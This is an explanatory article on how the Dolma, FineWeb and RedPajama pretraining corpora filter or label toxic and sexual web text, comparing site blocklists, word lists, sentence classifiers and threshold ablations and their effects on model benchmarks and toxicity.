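# Toxic and sexual content in open pretraining corpora: the filtering choices of Dolma, FineWeb and RedPajama

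## The three corpora and the problem of toxic text

Dolma, FineWeb and RedPajama are large public collections of text for training language models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, made Dolma. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, made FineWeb. Together AI, a cloud-computing company, made RedPajama with several universities and research groups. Most of the text in all three comes from the open web, which contains much abuse and pornography, so each team had to decide how to handle it. Removing such text may make a model less likely to produce it. Removal may also reduce the model's knowledge of subjects such as sexual health, criminal trials and the history of racism, because pages about them share much of their vocabulary with the pages a curator wants to remove. It may raise the model's test scores if the deleted pages were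 poor training material.

For Dolma, Ai2 deleted sentences that a trained classifier flagged. For FineWeb, Hugging Face blocked adult websites by address. For the second version of RedPajama, Together AI labeled pages and left users to decide what to remove. Outsiders can study these choices because the teams published them, which is unusual. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) observe in *The FineWeb Datasets* that developers often keep their curation methods secret, even when they release the finished model.

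### From web pages to training data

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. Developers run a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, through the model and adjust the model to better predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and corpus size is usually measured in tokens. Tuning for instructions or safety comes later.

Most of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied pages from the public web since 2007 and now releases a snapshot every month or two. The April 2024 snapshot holds 2.7 billion pages, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's report on how it built its corpus. Much of the text is menus, advertising, gibberish and repetition. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a first pass that kept only English pages and dropped very common paragraphs. This cut 175 terabytes to under 28 before the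 team applied any quality or toxicity filters.

Curators have a few basic tools for handling unwanted content. A blocklist is a list of websites or words, and curators remove or mark any page that matches it. A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples that scores a text between 0 and 1. Curators pick a threshold and remove whatever scores above it, so a lower threshold removes more. RedPajama uses the term "quality signal" for a measurement attached to a page, such as its word count, that later users can filter on.

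To test whether a filter helps, a team runs an ablation, which means training otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text and comparing them. Ablation models are small because a full training run for every decision would cost too much. Ai2 used models with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and stopped each run at 150 billion tokens. Teams usually compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In HellaSwag, for instance, a model has to pick the most likely continuation of a passage.

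The other common measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a given kind of text. A lower score means better prediction, whether or not the text is toxic. *Dolma*, the data sheet for the corpus's first version (Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), records that Ai2 planned to measure perplexity on texts that include posts from Gab and 4chan, two forums known for extremist content. A model with a low score on those posts predicts them well, which suits a researcher who studies such forums but may not suit a company that sells a chatbot.

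### RedPajama: a copy, then a pool

Together AI announced the first version, RedPajama-V1, in mid-April 2023. The company wanted to reproduce the training data of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had released earlier that year. Meta had described the data but not shared it. RedPajama-V1 contains 1.2 trillion tokens in seven parts. Nearly 90% of the tokens are web text: 878 billion from Common Crawl and 175 billion from C4, an older web corpus that other researchers had already cleaned. The rest is code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

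RedPajama V1 was meant to copy Meta's training data, so Together AI said in its launch announcement that it had tuned the quality filters to roughly match the token counts Meta had reported. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the processing steps for each part of V1, and none of them targets toxic or sexual text. The C4 part does inherit such a step, because C4 already excluded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad words".

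RedPajama-V2, released on 30 October 2023, has a different purpose. Together AI's release post, *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023), presents it as a base from which others can extract their own training sets. It covers 84 Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to April 2023 in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and contains 113 billion documents and more than 100 trillion tokens, most of it unfiltered. Weber and colleagues call the principle behind it versatility. They decline to prescribe what a good dataset is and instead supply over 40 quality signals. The team therefore wanted information about toxic text and had no reason to filter it out.

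RedPajama-V2 leaves filtering to the user. Together AI's *FAQ* (2024) warns against training on V2 as it stands and recommends filtering it for the intended application. The signals supplied for filtering cover only the 50 trillion or so tokens from pages whose wording is closer to Wikipedia's. The remaining 73 trillion tokens come without signals, so a developer who wants to use them has to build a toxicity filter from scratch.

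### Dolma: a corpus with a size to meet

Ai2 built Dolma to train its open language model, OLMo, and to let other researchers study how training data affects what a model can do. According to the version history on Ai2's Hugging Face page for the corpus, *Dolma* (2023), Ai2 released the first version on 18 August 2023 and version 1.6, which the main Dolma paper describes, on 31 January 2024. Version 1.7 followed in April 2024.

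Version 1.6 of Dolma has about 3 trillion tokens from six sources. Web pages supply 2,479 billion of them, or 81 per cent, and code from GitHub supplies another 411 billion. Reddit posts, which the first version lacked, add 89 billion, scientific papers add 70 billion, and out-of-copyright books and Wikipedia together add about 10 billion.

Three of Dolma's stated goals bear on toxic text. The team wanted to follow earlier data recipes where these were known, so that findings on Dolma would apply to other models. Where the recipes conflicted or didn't cover a decision, the team would choose the option that produced the best-performing models across a range of tasks. It also wanted 2 to 3 trillion tokens, because recent models had kept improving with more training text.

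A toxicity filter at Ai2 therefore had to satisfy several demands that could conflict. Performance meant scores on eight benchmarks of reading, science and common sense. None of them tests whether a model produces abuse, so the rule for settling doubtful cases could favour a filter that did nothing for safety or reject one that did a lot. The size target was a constraint partly of the team's own making. Soldaini and colleagues used 25 of the 97 snapshots that existed by February 2024. To save storage and computing costs, they had fetched only as much text as they expected to need, assuming that cleaning would shrink it at least tenfold. Every sentence a filter deleted reduced that fixed supply, which ultimately limited how strict the toxicity filter could be.

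### FineWeb: quality as whatever raises the score

Hugging Face released FineWeb in the spring of 2024 and published its report, *FineWeb* (2024), on 31 May. The corpus contains only English web text, with 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. By a common rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with more than 500 billion parameters, whereas Ai2 planned Dolma for models of up to 70 billion. Hugging Face has kept adding to FineWeb, and version 1.4.0, from July 2025, added six more snapshots, according to its changelog.

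FineWeb began as an attempt to reproduce and extend RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon language models. It grew into a long series of ablations, in which Hugging Face's team trained more than 70 small models to decide which cleaning steps to keep. In its report, the team describes filtering as the removal of data that lowers a model's performance and is therefore deemed "lower quality". By that definition, an insulting page is bad data only if it lowers the benchmark average. The team also wanted to preserve volume, so it rejected one of C4's rules that removed around 30 per cent of all tokens, even though that rule had given the largest single gain on HellaSwag.

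Penedo and colleagues took FineWeb's blocklist of adult websites from the RefinedWeb recipe they started with, and they mention it in one clause of their account of the basic filtering. The choice of list shows that they wanted to keep pornography out, but the blocklist did not come from the search for better benchmark scores that produced most of the corpus's other filters.

The three sizes are only roughly comparable. Each developer used a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Ai2 used LLaMA's, Hugging Face used the one from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Together AI used one from the French company Mistral. Together AI also estimated its total from a sample of 100 million documents.

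### Toxic, hateful, obscene, sexual

People use "toxic" loosely for any text a curator might want to remove, but a tool that finds one kind of toxic text can miss other kinds entirely.

- **Toxic** text insults or threatens someone or expresses hatred. A forum reply that calls another user a worthless idiot is toxic, though it concerns no group and contains nothing sexual.
- **Hateful** text attacks people for belonging to a group. An essay arguing in measured prose that immigrants are vermin is hateful without a single swear word.
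- **Obscene** text uses coarse language, which may have no target. A delighted concert review full of profanity is an example.
- **Sexual** text describes sex or sexual bodies. An erotic story about an affectionate couple is sexual and insults nobody. A clinic's page on contraception also deals with sex, and hardly any curator would mean to delete it.

"NSFW" ("not safe for work") covers obscene and sexual content. The categories overlap. For example, a message that threatens a woman with rape is toxic and sexual, and may well be hateful and obscene too.

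The three corpora differ in which kinds of toxic text their filters and signals cover. FineWeb's blocklist covers adult websites. RedPajama-V2's signals for harmful content, a count of blocked words and a flag for blocked websites, also focus on NSFW material, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge. Only Dolma's developer, Ai2, trained a classifier for hate, along with a second for NSFW text. A developer who reports filtering a corpus for "harmful content" may therefore have removed pornography but left in a politely worded essay that compares people to vermin.

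Even within one category, people disagree about what counts. Soldaini and colleagues state that "there is no single definition" of toxicity. They write that definitions vary with the task and with the social identities of the people who assemble a dataset, and that annotators' beliefs affect what a detector learns to catch. In practice, the tool used for each corpus determines what counts as toxic. In Dolma, that is any text the classifier scores above the threshold.

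### Why curators filter, and why they hold back

The usual reason for filtering toxic text is to make models trained on the corpus less likely to generate it. Soldaini and colleagues give this reason and cite several earlier projects that removed such text. They are also concerned that strangers may use any public corpus to train harmful models. Weber and colleagues write more briefly that web documents can contain harmful and offensive content, and that this "needs to be addressed".

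Besides filtering, the corpus builders could restrict use through a licence. Ai2 first released Dolma as a "medium-risk artifact" under a licence that restricted use of the corpus and anything derived from it. In April 2024 it moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a permissive licence that mainly requires attribution (Ai2, *Making a switch*, 2024). The new licence did not limit how people could use whatever the filter had missed.

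Removing too much text leaves too little to train on, because developers usually make only one or a few passes over a pretraining corpus, as Penedo and colleagues point out. This weighed more on Ai2, with its 25 snapshots, than on the other two teams. A more troubling objection to filtering is Soldaini and colleagues' warning that existing methods for detecting toxicity discriminate against minority groups. If so, a filter meant to protect people can delete what they write. Soldaini and colleagues also concede that nobody can inspect a corpus of this size in full, and that they cannot fully account for the harm done by including or removing particular content. Their stated policy was to follow accepted practice where it existed and to take "a measured approach" where the literature was divided, as they say it is on removing toxic content.

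Together AI objects that the right filter depends on the use. A company building a tool to detect hate speech needs examples of it, while one building a homework helper for children does not. This is a good argument for publishing an unfiltered pool, but it gives less help to a developer training one general-purpose model for everybody, who must still choose a filter and accept its errors.

| Corpus | What the team examines | What happens to a match |
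|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.6 | Single sentences, scored by classifiers for hate and for NSFW content | Ai2 deletes the sentence |
| FineWeb | Web addresses, compared with a blocklist of adult sites | Hugging Face removes the page |
| RedPajama-V2 | Words and web addresses, compared with two blocklists | The page stays, with a label, and the user decides |

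## Choosing a filter: blocked websites, blocked words, classifiers or labels

None of the three teams reports comparing different kinds of filter on the same pages. Each relied on precedent and argument, and they disagree mainly about what a filter should examine. Checking a page's address takes almost no computation but reveals little about what that page contains. The text reveals much more, but every tool that analyzes it makes mistakes.

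### Blocking websites

FineWeb took its blocklist from RefinedWeb, a corpus built by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the French company LightOn. Guilherme Penedo is first author of the papers on both corpora. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes two checks on each page's address. The first compares the domain with a list of about 4.6 million banned domains, and the second searches the address for suspicious words. Both checks run before any text is extracted, so discarding a page at this stage takes very little computation.

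The University of Toulouse Capitole in France maintains the UT1 domain list, which began as a blocklist for universities. The list sorts sites by category, and the RefinedWeb team chose which categories to use.

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Adult sites, from erotica to hard pornography | 4,516,478 |
| Phishing and malware | 42,445 |
| Dating | 3,829 |
| Online casinos and regulated French gambling sites | 1,434 |
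| File hosting | 909 |
| Sites related to denial-of-service attacks | 421 |
| Hate and racism | 390 |
| Online chat | 244 |
| Sites with some adult content | 153 |

Almost 99 per cent of the blocklist's entries are adult sites, and fewer than one in ten thousand are hate or racism sites. In practice, the list mainly filters out pornography, and a page of racist abuse gets through unless it is on one of those few hundred sites.

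Penedo and colleagues found that the list also contained harmless sites. They ran it on 832 million pages, of which 6.04 million (0.73 per cent) matched, and then inspected by hand every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages. Fewer than 100 of these entries were blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, which they removed from the list. These sites had produced a significant share of the matches because each had thousands of pages. The team does not report checking entries with fewer matches, so smaller harmless sites may still be on the list.

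The second check can catch adult sites that nobody has listed yet. It uses three lists of words, which differ in how much evidence they require:

- **Strict list:** unmistakably pornographic terms. One match anywhere in the address is enough, even inside a longer string or across dots and hyphens, because some sites break words up to evade filters.
- **Hard list:** words such as "porn". One match is enough, but only as a whole word.
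- **Soft list:** words such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort". The address must contain at least two.

The team kept ambiguous strings off the strict list. Matching "ass" inside longer words, for instance, would ban every address that contains "massachusetts". The two-match rule protects medical and legal sites, whose addresses may well contain one soft word. The filter checks only addresses, not page text, but to compile its lists the team read through data by hand and looked at pages that ToxicBERT, a toxicity classifier, had given unusually high scores.

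Penedo and colleagues filter pages by web address instead of content. Citing earlier studies by other researchers, they say that classifiers that read the text may remove too much writing by minorities, and that word lists may remove too many legal and medical pages. They also wanted trillions of tokens without labour-intensive curation, and a filter that needs only an address suited that goal.

Penedo and colleagues adopted part of this setup for FineWeb. Their paper mentions the blocklist of adult sites but not the scoring of words in addresses, so it is unclear whether FineWeb uses the second check. The RefinedWeb team also blocked Wikipedia and other sources that developers often add separately, but FineWeb contains Wikipedia pages. FineWeb's data sheet lists filtering by address as the measure against both NSFW and toxic content, so no step targets abuse on ordinary websites.

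Hugging Face did use a classifier on page content to make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller educational corpus. The team had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a classifier on most of those ratings, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. That run took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. The team therefore had the technical means to build a similar classifier for toxicity, though running it would have taken much more computing than checking addresses against a list.

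### Blocking words

C4 uses the simplest text-based filter, which removes any page containing a word on a blocklist. The public list is called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", usually shortened to LDNOOBW.

A blocked-word rule needs no training data and works on any website, and anyone can read the list and predict which pages it will remove. But it treats a page with one listed word the same as a page with a hundred, ignores context, and misses abuse that avoids the listed words.

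The FineWeb team mention C4's word-list rule when describing earlier corpora, but it is not among the C4 rules they report testing. Those rules covered features such as missing punctuation, very short pages, cookie notices and curly brackets, which usually indicate computer code. Penedo and colleagues give no reason for leaving out the word list. They are very unlikely to have overlooked it, since Colin Raffel, the first author of the C4 paper, also co-wrote theirs.

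Models trained on text filtered with the C4 rules the team tested, which did not include the word list, matched C4's score on HellaSwag. C4's strong score on that benchmark therefore probably did not depend on the list. This evidence is incomplete because the team had already removed adult websites from the text.

Dolma and RedPajama-V1 each contain a C4 portion, so the word rule affected part of both. The larger Common Crawl portion of RedPajama-V1 had no toxicity filter, but Weber and colleagues applied a quality filter to it. They collected 300,000 pages that Wikipedia cites, trained a classifier to recognise similar pages, and discarded everything that scored below 0.25. This probably removed a good deal of pornography, since Wikipedia seldom cites it, but they report no measurement of that effect.

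Ai2 put Dolma's C4 portion through nearly all of its own web pipeline, including the toxicity classifiers. Pages from C4 therefore had to pass the word list and then the classifiers, while pages taken directly from Common Crawl had to pass only the classifiers.

### Classifying sentences

Ai2 trained its two classifiers with FastText, which is fast enough to run on billions of pages. The classifiers use single words and word pairs to classify a text. The training examples came from the 2017 Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, a collection of online comments published by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. Each comment has zero or more of six tags: "toxic", "severe toxic", "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate".

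A FastText classifier of this kind needs examples of text it should flag (positives) and text it shouldn't (negatives). Soldaini and colleagues used the six tags to build two sets of examples, one for a "hate" model and one for an "NSFW" model.

| Tags on the comment | Example for the "hate" model | Example for the "NSFW" model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Negative | Negative |
| "Obscene" only | Negative | Positive |
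| "Insult" only | Positive | Negative |
| "Insult" and "obscene" | Positive | Positive |
| "Identity hate" only | Positive | Negative |

Any tag other than "obscene" makes a comment a positive example for the "hate" model. This category is much wider than hatred of a group. It includes calling another user an idiot as well as attacking Muslims, so "abuse" would be a more accurate name.

Every tagged comment in the Jigsaw data is a positive example for at least one of the two models, and Ai2 deletes a sentence if either model scores it above the threshold. Training the models separately would let a curator filter one kind of text more strictly than the other, but Ai2 describes a single threshold for both.

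Despite its name, the "NSFW" model can miss sexual content, because none of the six Jigsaw tags stands for it. An affectionate comment about sex, in mild language, would carry no tag and would therefore train both models not to flag such text. Soldaini and colleagues write that the model catches toxic content on sexual or obscene topics, "not sexual content in general". An explicit story full of coarse words might still score high, because its vocabulary resembles that of the obscene comments, but a gentler story probably would not. The web pipeline they describe also lacks a blocklist of adult sites, which would catch many explicit stories whatever their tone.

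Ai2 split each page into sentences with BlingFire, a Microsoft tool. Deleting single sentences keeps most of a page that contains one offensive line. A news report that quotes a threat, for example, may lose the quotation but keep the rest of the story. But the classifier scores the quotation without the words around it, so it cannot distinguish a reporter quoting a threat from the person who made it. Deletion can also leave gaps in an argument, such as a reply to an insult that is no longer there.

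The data sheet in the Dolma paper is inconsistent about whether Ai2 removed toxic sentences or the whole documents containing them. Its list of processing steps describes removing sentences, but an answer about offensive content describes removing "documents that contained sentences" classified as toxic, which would discard far more text. Ai2 almost certainly removed only the sentences, since that matches the main description of the filter.

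Ai2 ran the classifiers on Common Crawl, C4 and Reddit. The paper lists no toxicity step for code, scientific papers, books or Wikipedia, which together make up about 491 billion tokens, or 16 per cent of the corpus. Most of these sources contain little abuse. But most of the books were published before 1927, and any racial slurs in them would have stayed in.

Reddit received the most thorough treatment, because its users and moderators had already done some of the sorting:

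- Ai2 excluded everything from 26,123 banned or NSFW subreddits, as Reddit calls its topic forums. The team merged several existing lists of banned subreddits and added any subreddit where more than 10 per cent of posts had an NSFW tag.
- It dropped posts that their authors had marked "over 18" or deleted, and posts that moderators had removed.
- It dropped comments with a score below three (votes for minus votes against), partly because low-scoring comments are more likely to provoke heated exchanges.
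- It ran the two classifiers on what was left.

Ai2 also removed comments shorter than 500 characters. This was a quality rule, but it must have removed a great many one-line insults.

The table below applies the rules to four invented pages. The entries for Dolma are guesses, because a classifier's score depends on the exact wording.

| Page | Website blocklist | C4's word list | Dolma's classifiers |
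|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle erotic story on a listed adult site | Removed | Kept, if it contains no listed word | Probably kept |
| Court report that quotes an obscene threat | Kept | Removed | Quotation probably deleted |
| Insults without swear words on a general forum | Kept | Kept | Most sentences probably deleted |
| Politely worded racist essay on a blogging platform | Kept | Kept | Probably kept |

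The racist essay would probably survive all three filters. A classifier is most useful for the forum insults, because blocking web addresses or swear words would miss them.

### Labelling pages

RedPajama-V2 has two labels for NSFW content. One counts words on the LDNOOBW list, and the other flags websites on the UT1 list. Weber and colleagues took the word count from C4 and the website flag from RefinedWeb so that users could reproduce those corpora's rules or create their own.

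A user who wants C4's word rule can drop every page with a count above zero. Another might allow two or three listed words in a long article but none in a short one. A third might ignore the count and drop only the flagged domains. Each can change the filter later because the text is still there. Dolma's users don't have this choice because Ai2 does not offer the text from before filtering for download. Anyone who wants the deleted sentences back has to ask the team or return to Common Crawl.

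The quality of the labels depends on the lists behind them. The word count shows how many listed words a page contains but not which ones, so the user has to check the text to tell a racial slur from an anatomical term. The domain flag may have a more serious fault. Weber and colleagues describe it as a check against the UT1 list and don't mention correcting the list as the RefinedWeb team did. If they made no such correction, a user who drops every flagged page may lose the blogging platforms and pop-culture sites that the RefinedWeb team kept. Because both labels focus on NSFW content, Weber and colleagues suggest grouping pages by topic as a promising way to build further content filters.

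Other developers have also kept toxic text in their training data, or appear to have. Soldaini and colleagues report in a survey of published practice that Google identified toxic text for its PaLM 2 model and dealt with it using control tokens, which are special markers in the training text. Meta seems to have left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data and addressed the problem in a later stage of training. For GPT-4, OpenAI instead combined word lists with classifiers to remove erotic content and other documents that broke its usage policies. These summaries of the companies' disclosures don't include the thresholds or lists needed to copy the methods.

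### One blocklist for a thousand languages

Hugging Face kept the website blocklist when it extended its work beyond English. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe a corpus of about 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. They applied the blocklist to almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, extracted the text and set aside the English pages, which left about 60 per cent of the documents. They then adapted the later steps, such as the quality filters, to each language.

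For a corpus in many languages, a website blocklist has the advantage of working the same way on a page in Telugu as on one in English, as long as somebody has listed the site. Dolma's classifiers were trained on English comments, and building equivalents for 1,000 languages would require tagged comments in each, or a model that could transfer what it learned from one language to another. Even a word list needs a competent speaker of each language to write it.

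Penedo and colleagues do not report testing how well the blocklist covers adult sites outside the major languages. They trained models in nine languages, from Arabic to Turkish, to check language identification, duplicate removal, quality filtering and the repetition of selected documents, but the blocklist was already in place when those experiments began.

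## Setting the threshold and testing the effect on model performance

Of the three teams, only Ai2 tested a toxicity filter by itself. Soldaini and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on three versions of Dolma's web text: unfiltered, filtered at a permissive threshold of 0.4, and filtered at a strict threshold of 0.0004. They stopped each run at 150 billion tokens and compared the scores. The strict threshold generally produced better models, but Ai2 built Dolma with the permissive one.

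### Ai2's two thresholds

The team found that the classifiers' sentence scores cluster near 0 and near 1, so moving a threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, would change little. It set one threshold between the clusters to limit how much text it lost, and another barely above zero to remove even slightly toxic text. The table shows what each threshold would do to three invented sentences with invented scores.

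| Sentence | Score | Permissive threshold (0.4) | Strict threshold (0.0004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The library closes at six on Fridays." | 0.0001 | Kept | Kept |
| "Check each breast for lumps once a month." | 0.02 | Kept | Deleted |
| "You are a worthless idiot." | 0.98 | Deleted | Deleted |

The permissive threshold removed 5.5 to 7.3 per cent of the text, and the strict one removed 29.1 to 34.9 per cent. About a quarter of the text therefore scored between the two thresholds, as the second sentence did.

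Filtering improved performance over the unfiltered baseline. Soldaini and colleagues show this in the main text for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the likely continuation of a passage. Their appendix adds five other benchmarks. Two cover school science, and the others cover elementary science facts combined with common knowledge, everyday physics, and working out what a pronoun refers to. They publish the results as curves over the course of training, without a table of final scores, and say only that the strict threshold "generally" did better, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

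The team also measured perplexity on many kinds of text, including posts from 4chan, Gab and masculinist forums, and tweets in African American English. But the experiment did not test whether models could recognise abuse or measure how often they produced it. It therefore supports the claim that strict filtering raises benchmark scores, but not that it makes models less abusive. Ai2 ran similar tests on the Reddit portion, which also did not measure how well models recognised abuse or how often they produced it.

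Soldaini and colleagues warn that decisions based on models of about 1 billion parameters may not suit larger ones, and many language models have 7 to 70 billion. Every model in the experiment was also trained on 150 billion tokens, however much text the filter had removed from the full corpus, so the experiment compared the quality of the text and could not show any harm from running short of it.

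### Toxicity or general quality?

Abusive text makes up much less than a third of the web, so much of what the strict threshold removed must have been harmless text that scored slightly above zero. The classifiers were trained on online comments, so words common in heated comments may push a harmless sentence just over 0.0004, while a sentence from an encyclopedia stays below it. If so, the strict threshold works partly as a general quality filter that favours formal, edited prose, which could explain some of the gain in benchmark scores.

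Soldaini and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary quality filter that removes the same amount of text, which would have tested this explanation. They did find that the toxicity filter and their quality rules mostly flag different documents, and that performance rose further when they combined quality filtering, content filtering and the removal of duplicate paragraphs. The toxicity filter therefore doesn't just duplicate the quality rules, but it may still detect some aspect of quality that they miss.

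### What the strict threshold would have cost

Ai2 chose the permissive threshold to make sure it reached its minimum number of tokens. Its filters together removed more text than the team had expected, so it sampled 87 million documents to check whether the same ones triggered several filters. The correlations were generally low. One of the few positive ones was between hate speech and personal details such as email addresses, probably because people often direct hate speech at other people.

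Filters remove more text in total when they overlap less. One of Ai2's two sets of quality rules marked 15.2 per cent of characters for removal and the other marked 22.7 per cent. If the second set had marked everything the first did, the two together would have removed 22.7 per cent. If they acted independently, they would have removed 34.5 per cent. Adding the strict toxicity filter would then leave about 45 per cent of the original text, while adding the permissive one would leave about 61 per cent.

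Soldaini and colleagues do not say how large Dolma would have been under the strict threshold, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The Common Crawl portion contains 2.28 trillion tokens after permissive filtering. Dolma's total of 2.479 trillion tokens of web text almost certainly includes C4 as well. The permissive threshold kept 92.7 to 94.5 per cent of the text, and the strict one would have kept 65.1 to 70.9 per cent. If the filters act independently, the strict threshold would have reduced the Common Crawl portion to between 1.6 and 1.7 trillion tokens.

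The same cut to C4 and Reddit would leave the whole corpus with about 2.3 to 2.4 trillion tokens, still within the team's stated target of 2 to 3 trillion. Ai2 may therefore have been able to use the strict threshold, unless the minimum it had in mind was close to 3 trillion.

According to the data sheet in the same paper, the 0.4 threshold marked only 1.01 per cent of the data for removal, far below the 5.5 to 7.3 per cent in the main text. Soldaini and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two figures may describe different stages of processing or different units of text. With the lower figure, the estimate for Common Crawl under the strict threshold falls slightly, to between 1.5 and 1.6 trillion tokens.

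The team promised to start future versions with more Common Crawl text and use stricter thresholds. More raw text would ease the conflict between corpus size and model performance. Soldaini and colleagues later reported that Dolma 1.7 significantly improved the same model's benchmark performance, but they did not say whether toxicity filtering contributed.

### FineWeb's blocklist in a bundle of filters

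Hugging Face tested its blocklist of adult websites only together with other filters. Penedo and colleagues compared unfiltered text with text that had passed the blocklist, an English-language check, and rules against low-quality and repetitive pages. For each version of the data, they trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of about 28 billion tokens, and averaged the scores to make a chance result less likely.

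The bundle clearly improved performance, but the blocklist probably contributed little. When the RefinedWeb team ran its version of the list on a large sample, fewer than 1 per cent of pages matched. Removing so few pages would have only a small effect on a benchmark average, which random variation between runs could easily hide. Later in the project, Penedo and colleagues did not train separate models for C4 rules that each removed less than 0.5 per cent of tokens, a cut-off the blocklist would not have exceeded by much.

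The team's benchmarks covered common sense, science and general knowledge. Like Ai2, the team did not report testing whether filtering changed a model's ability to recognise toxic text or its tendency to produce it.

### RedPajama-V2's rule sets

Weber and colleagues at Together AI tested many combinations of their quality signals to show that filtering the same pool in different ways leads to very different models. They trained models with 468 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and a few with 1.6 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Their benchmarks tested language understanding, common sense and knowledge, but not the recognition of abuse.

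Several of the combinations use the "C4 rules", but Weber and colleagues do not say whether these include C4's word list, so it is unclear whether the experiments included a toxicity filter.

One pair of small models comes closest to testing the effect of the word list. Both used the same classifier and the same rules for recognising natural language. The first model used the full set of C4 rules and averaged 36.7 on the benchmarks, while the second used only the C4 rules that act on single lines and averaged 36.4. The word list acts on whole pages, so if the team used it at all, it filtered only the first model's data. But other page-level rules differed too, and the 0.3-point gap is small. The second model was much better at predicting varied text, with a perplexity of 52.9 against 67.9 on a collection of texts from many different sources.

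The larger models do not settle the question. One trained on data filtered with C4 rules averaged 47.9, and one trained without them averaged 50.0, but the two also differed in their other rules and the classifier.

### Why rankings of corpora do not help

It is tempting to compare finished corpora instead. Weber and colleagues trained the same 468-million-parameter model on several of them.

| Training text | Treatment of toxic or sexual text | Average score |
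|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Website blocklist and suspicious words in addresses | 37.9 |
| FineWeb | Website blocklist | 36.5 |
| RedPajama-V2, one unfiltered snapshot | None | 36.4 |
| Dolma 1.7, Common Crawl portion | Sentence classifiers, as described for version 1.6 | 36.0 |
| C4 | Word list | 35.8 |

Something other than the toxicity filter must account for most of the differences in the table. RefinedWeb and FineWeb treat adult sites in much the same way, yet the gap between them is 1.4 points, almost three times the gap between FineWeb and Dolma. The corpora also differ in their snapshots, text extraction, deduplication and definitions of quality. The table therefore doesn't establish that blocking websites is better than classifying sentences, or that no filter is better than a word list, even though the scores point in that direction.

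### An outside test with five thresholds

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test in which only the filter varied, while the corpus and the design of the 1.5-billion-parameter models stayed the same. The models are small and old by current standards, but the experiment measured how well they recognised toxic text and avoided producing it, two abilities that the corpus builders had not tested.

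The researchers rebuilt C4 without its word list and scored every document with Perspective, a toxicity detector from Jigsaw, whose comment data Ai2 also used. They made five filtered versions, each without the documents that scored above a set threshold, from 0.95 down to 0.3, and trained a new model on each. They also tried C4's word list and an "inverse" filter that removed only the least toxic documents.

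They then measured three abilities:

- **Answering questions.** They trained each model further on one set of questions, then tested it on a large collection of others, from Wikipedia facts to biomedicine.
- **Recognising toxic text.** They trained each model further on labelled examples of hate speech, stereotypes and subtle insults to minorities, then tested it on new ones.
- **Producing toxic text.** They gave each model the start of a passage, collected 25 continuations, and used Perspective to judge them. They also tested prompts that mention gender, race or religion.

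The table gives the change from the model trained on unfiltered C4, in per cent. For toxic output, a negative number is an improvement.

| Filter | Text kept | Answering questions | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | +1.6 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
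| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.3 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.1 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| C4's word list | 79% | Not reported | −1.8 | −25.6 |

(A shorter table in the main text gives −2.7 for question answering at 0.5, apparently copied from the result for 0.3.)

Filtering at a threshold of 0.3 cut the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 41.8 to 19.8 per cent. This may overstate the filter's effect, because Perspective was used both to filter the training data and to measure toxicity in the output. But filtering with the word list, which does not depend on Perspective, also reduced toxic output, by about a quarter.

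Filtering also made the model worse at recognizing toxic text. The loss was small on the easier tests but much larger on a set of hateful messages that people had written to fool detectors, where the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 at the 0.3 threshold. A company building a moderation tool would have reason to avoid that filter.

The word list also removed more text than necessary. It removed 21 per cent of C4, while the 0.7 threshold removed 14 per cent and had nearly the same effect on both toxicity measures. On the Pile, a mixed corpus of books, code, papers and web text, the list removed 29 per cent of the text, and a 0.5 threshold did about as well by removing 19 per cent.

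### Why the two experiments disagree

In Ai2's experiment, filtering raised benchmark scores, and more filtering generally raised them further. But in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, all but the mildest filter lowered question-answering scores. They suggest that the models may have had less text to learn from. The kind of text removed also mattered, because a quality filter that kept 73 per cent of C4 raised the question-answering average by more than 1 per cent, while the toxicity filter that kept 76 per cent lowered it by about 2 per cent.

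The toxicity filter seems to have removed some good writing. The most toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as the average, and Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents scored higher for text quality than the least toxic ones. Books help explain this in the Pile, since novels contain both careful prose and plenty of swearing and sex. Deleting a whole document for its toxicity discards the careful prose too, whereas Ai2 deleted single sentences and could keep the rest.

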